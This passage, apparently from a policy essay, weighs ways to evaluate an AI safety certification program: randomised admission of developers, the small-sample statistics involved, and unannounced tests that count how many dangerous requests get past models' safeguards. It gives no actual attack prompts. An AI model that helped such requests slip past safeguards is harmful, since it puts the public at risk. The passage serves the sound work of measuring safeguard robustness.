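If six developers qualified, the regulator could admit three at random in the first year and the other three in the second, and compare the two groups before the second group joins. Random order removes selection bias on average, because a company's carefulness doesn't affect when it gets in. But six companies is a very small sample. There are 20 ways to choose three companies from six, so even if the program had no effect, the early group would have the three best safety records 1 time in 20. That is the clearest result the experiment could produce, and it would only just meet the usual 5 percent standard for statistical significance.

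Companies in the second group might also improve their practices while they waited, which would make the program look less effective than it was. They would also complain, because a company releasing models at the median pace would release seven or eight during a year's wait. A regulator could reduce the unfairness by randomising smaller things, such as which of a developer's teams the auditors visit first. This would provide more comparisons and test whether the audits work, but it couldn't measure the effect of the status as a whole.

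#### Surprise tests

Outside testers could send the same set of dangerous requests to each developer's public models, without warning, and record how many get past the safeguards. They could test nonmembers the same way, as ordinary customers, so this is the easiest measure to compare across companies. Detecting a change takes many requests. If 10 of 200 requests succeed before a developer joins and 4 of 200 afterwards, the failure rate has fallen from 5 to 2 percent, but a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in ten even if the safeguards had not changed. With 1,000 requests each time and the same rates, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

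Testers would have to keep some requests secret and replace old ones as attackers' methods changed, which would make scores from different years harder to compare. Changes in the models also make comparison harder. A 2 percent failure rate on a model that can help design a weapon is worse than a 5 percent rate on one that can't. A developer's score could therefore improve every year while its products became more dangerous.
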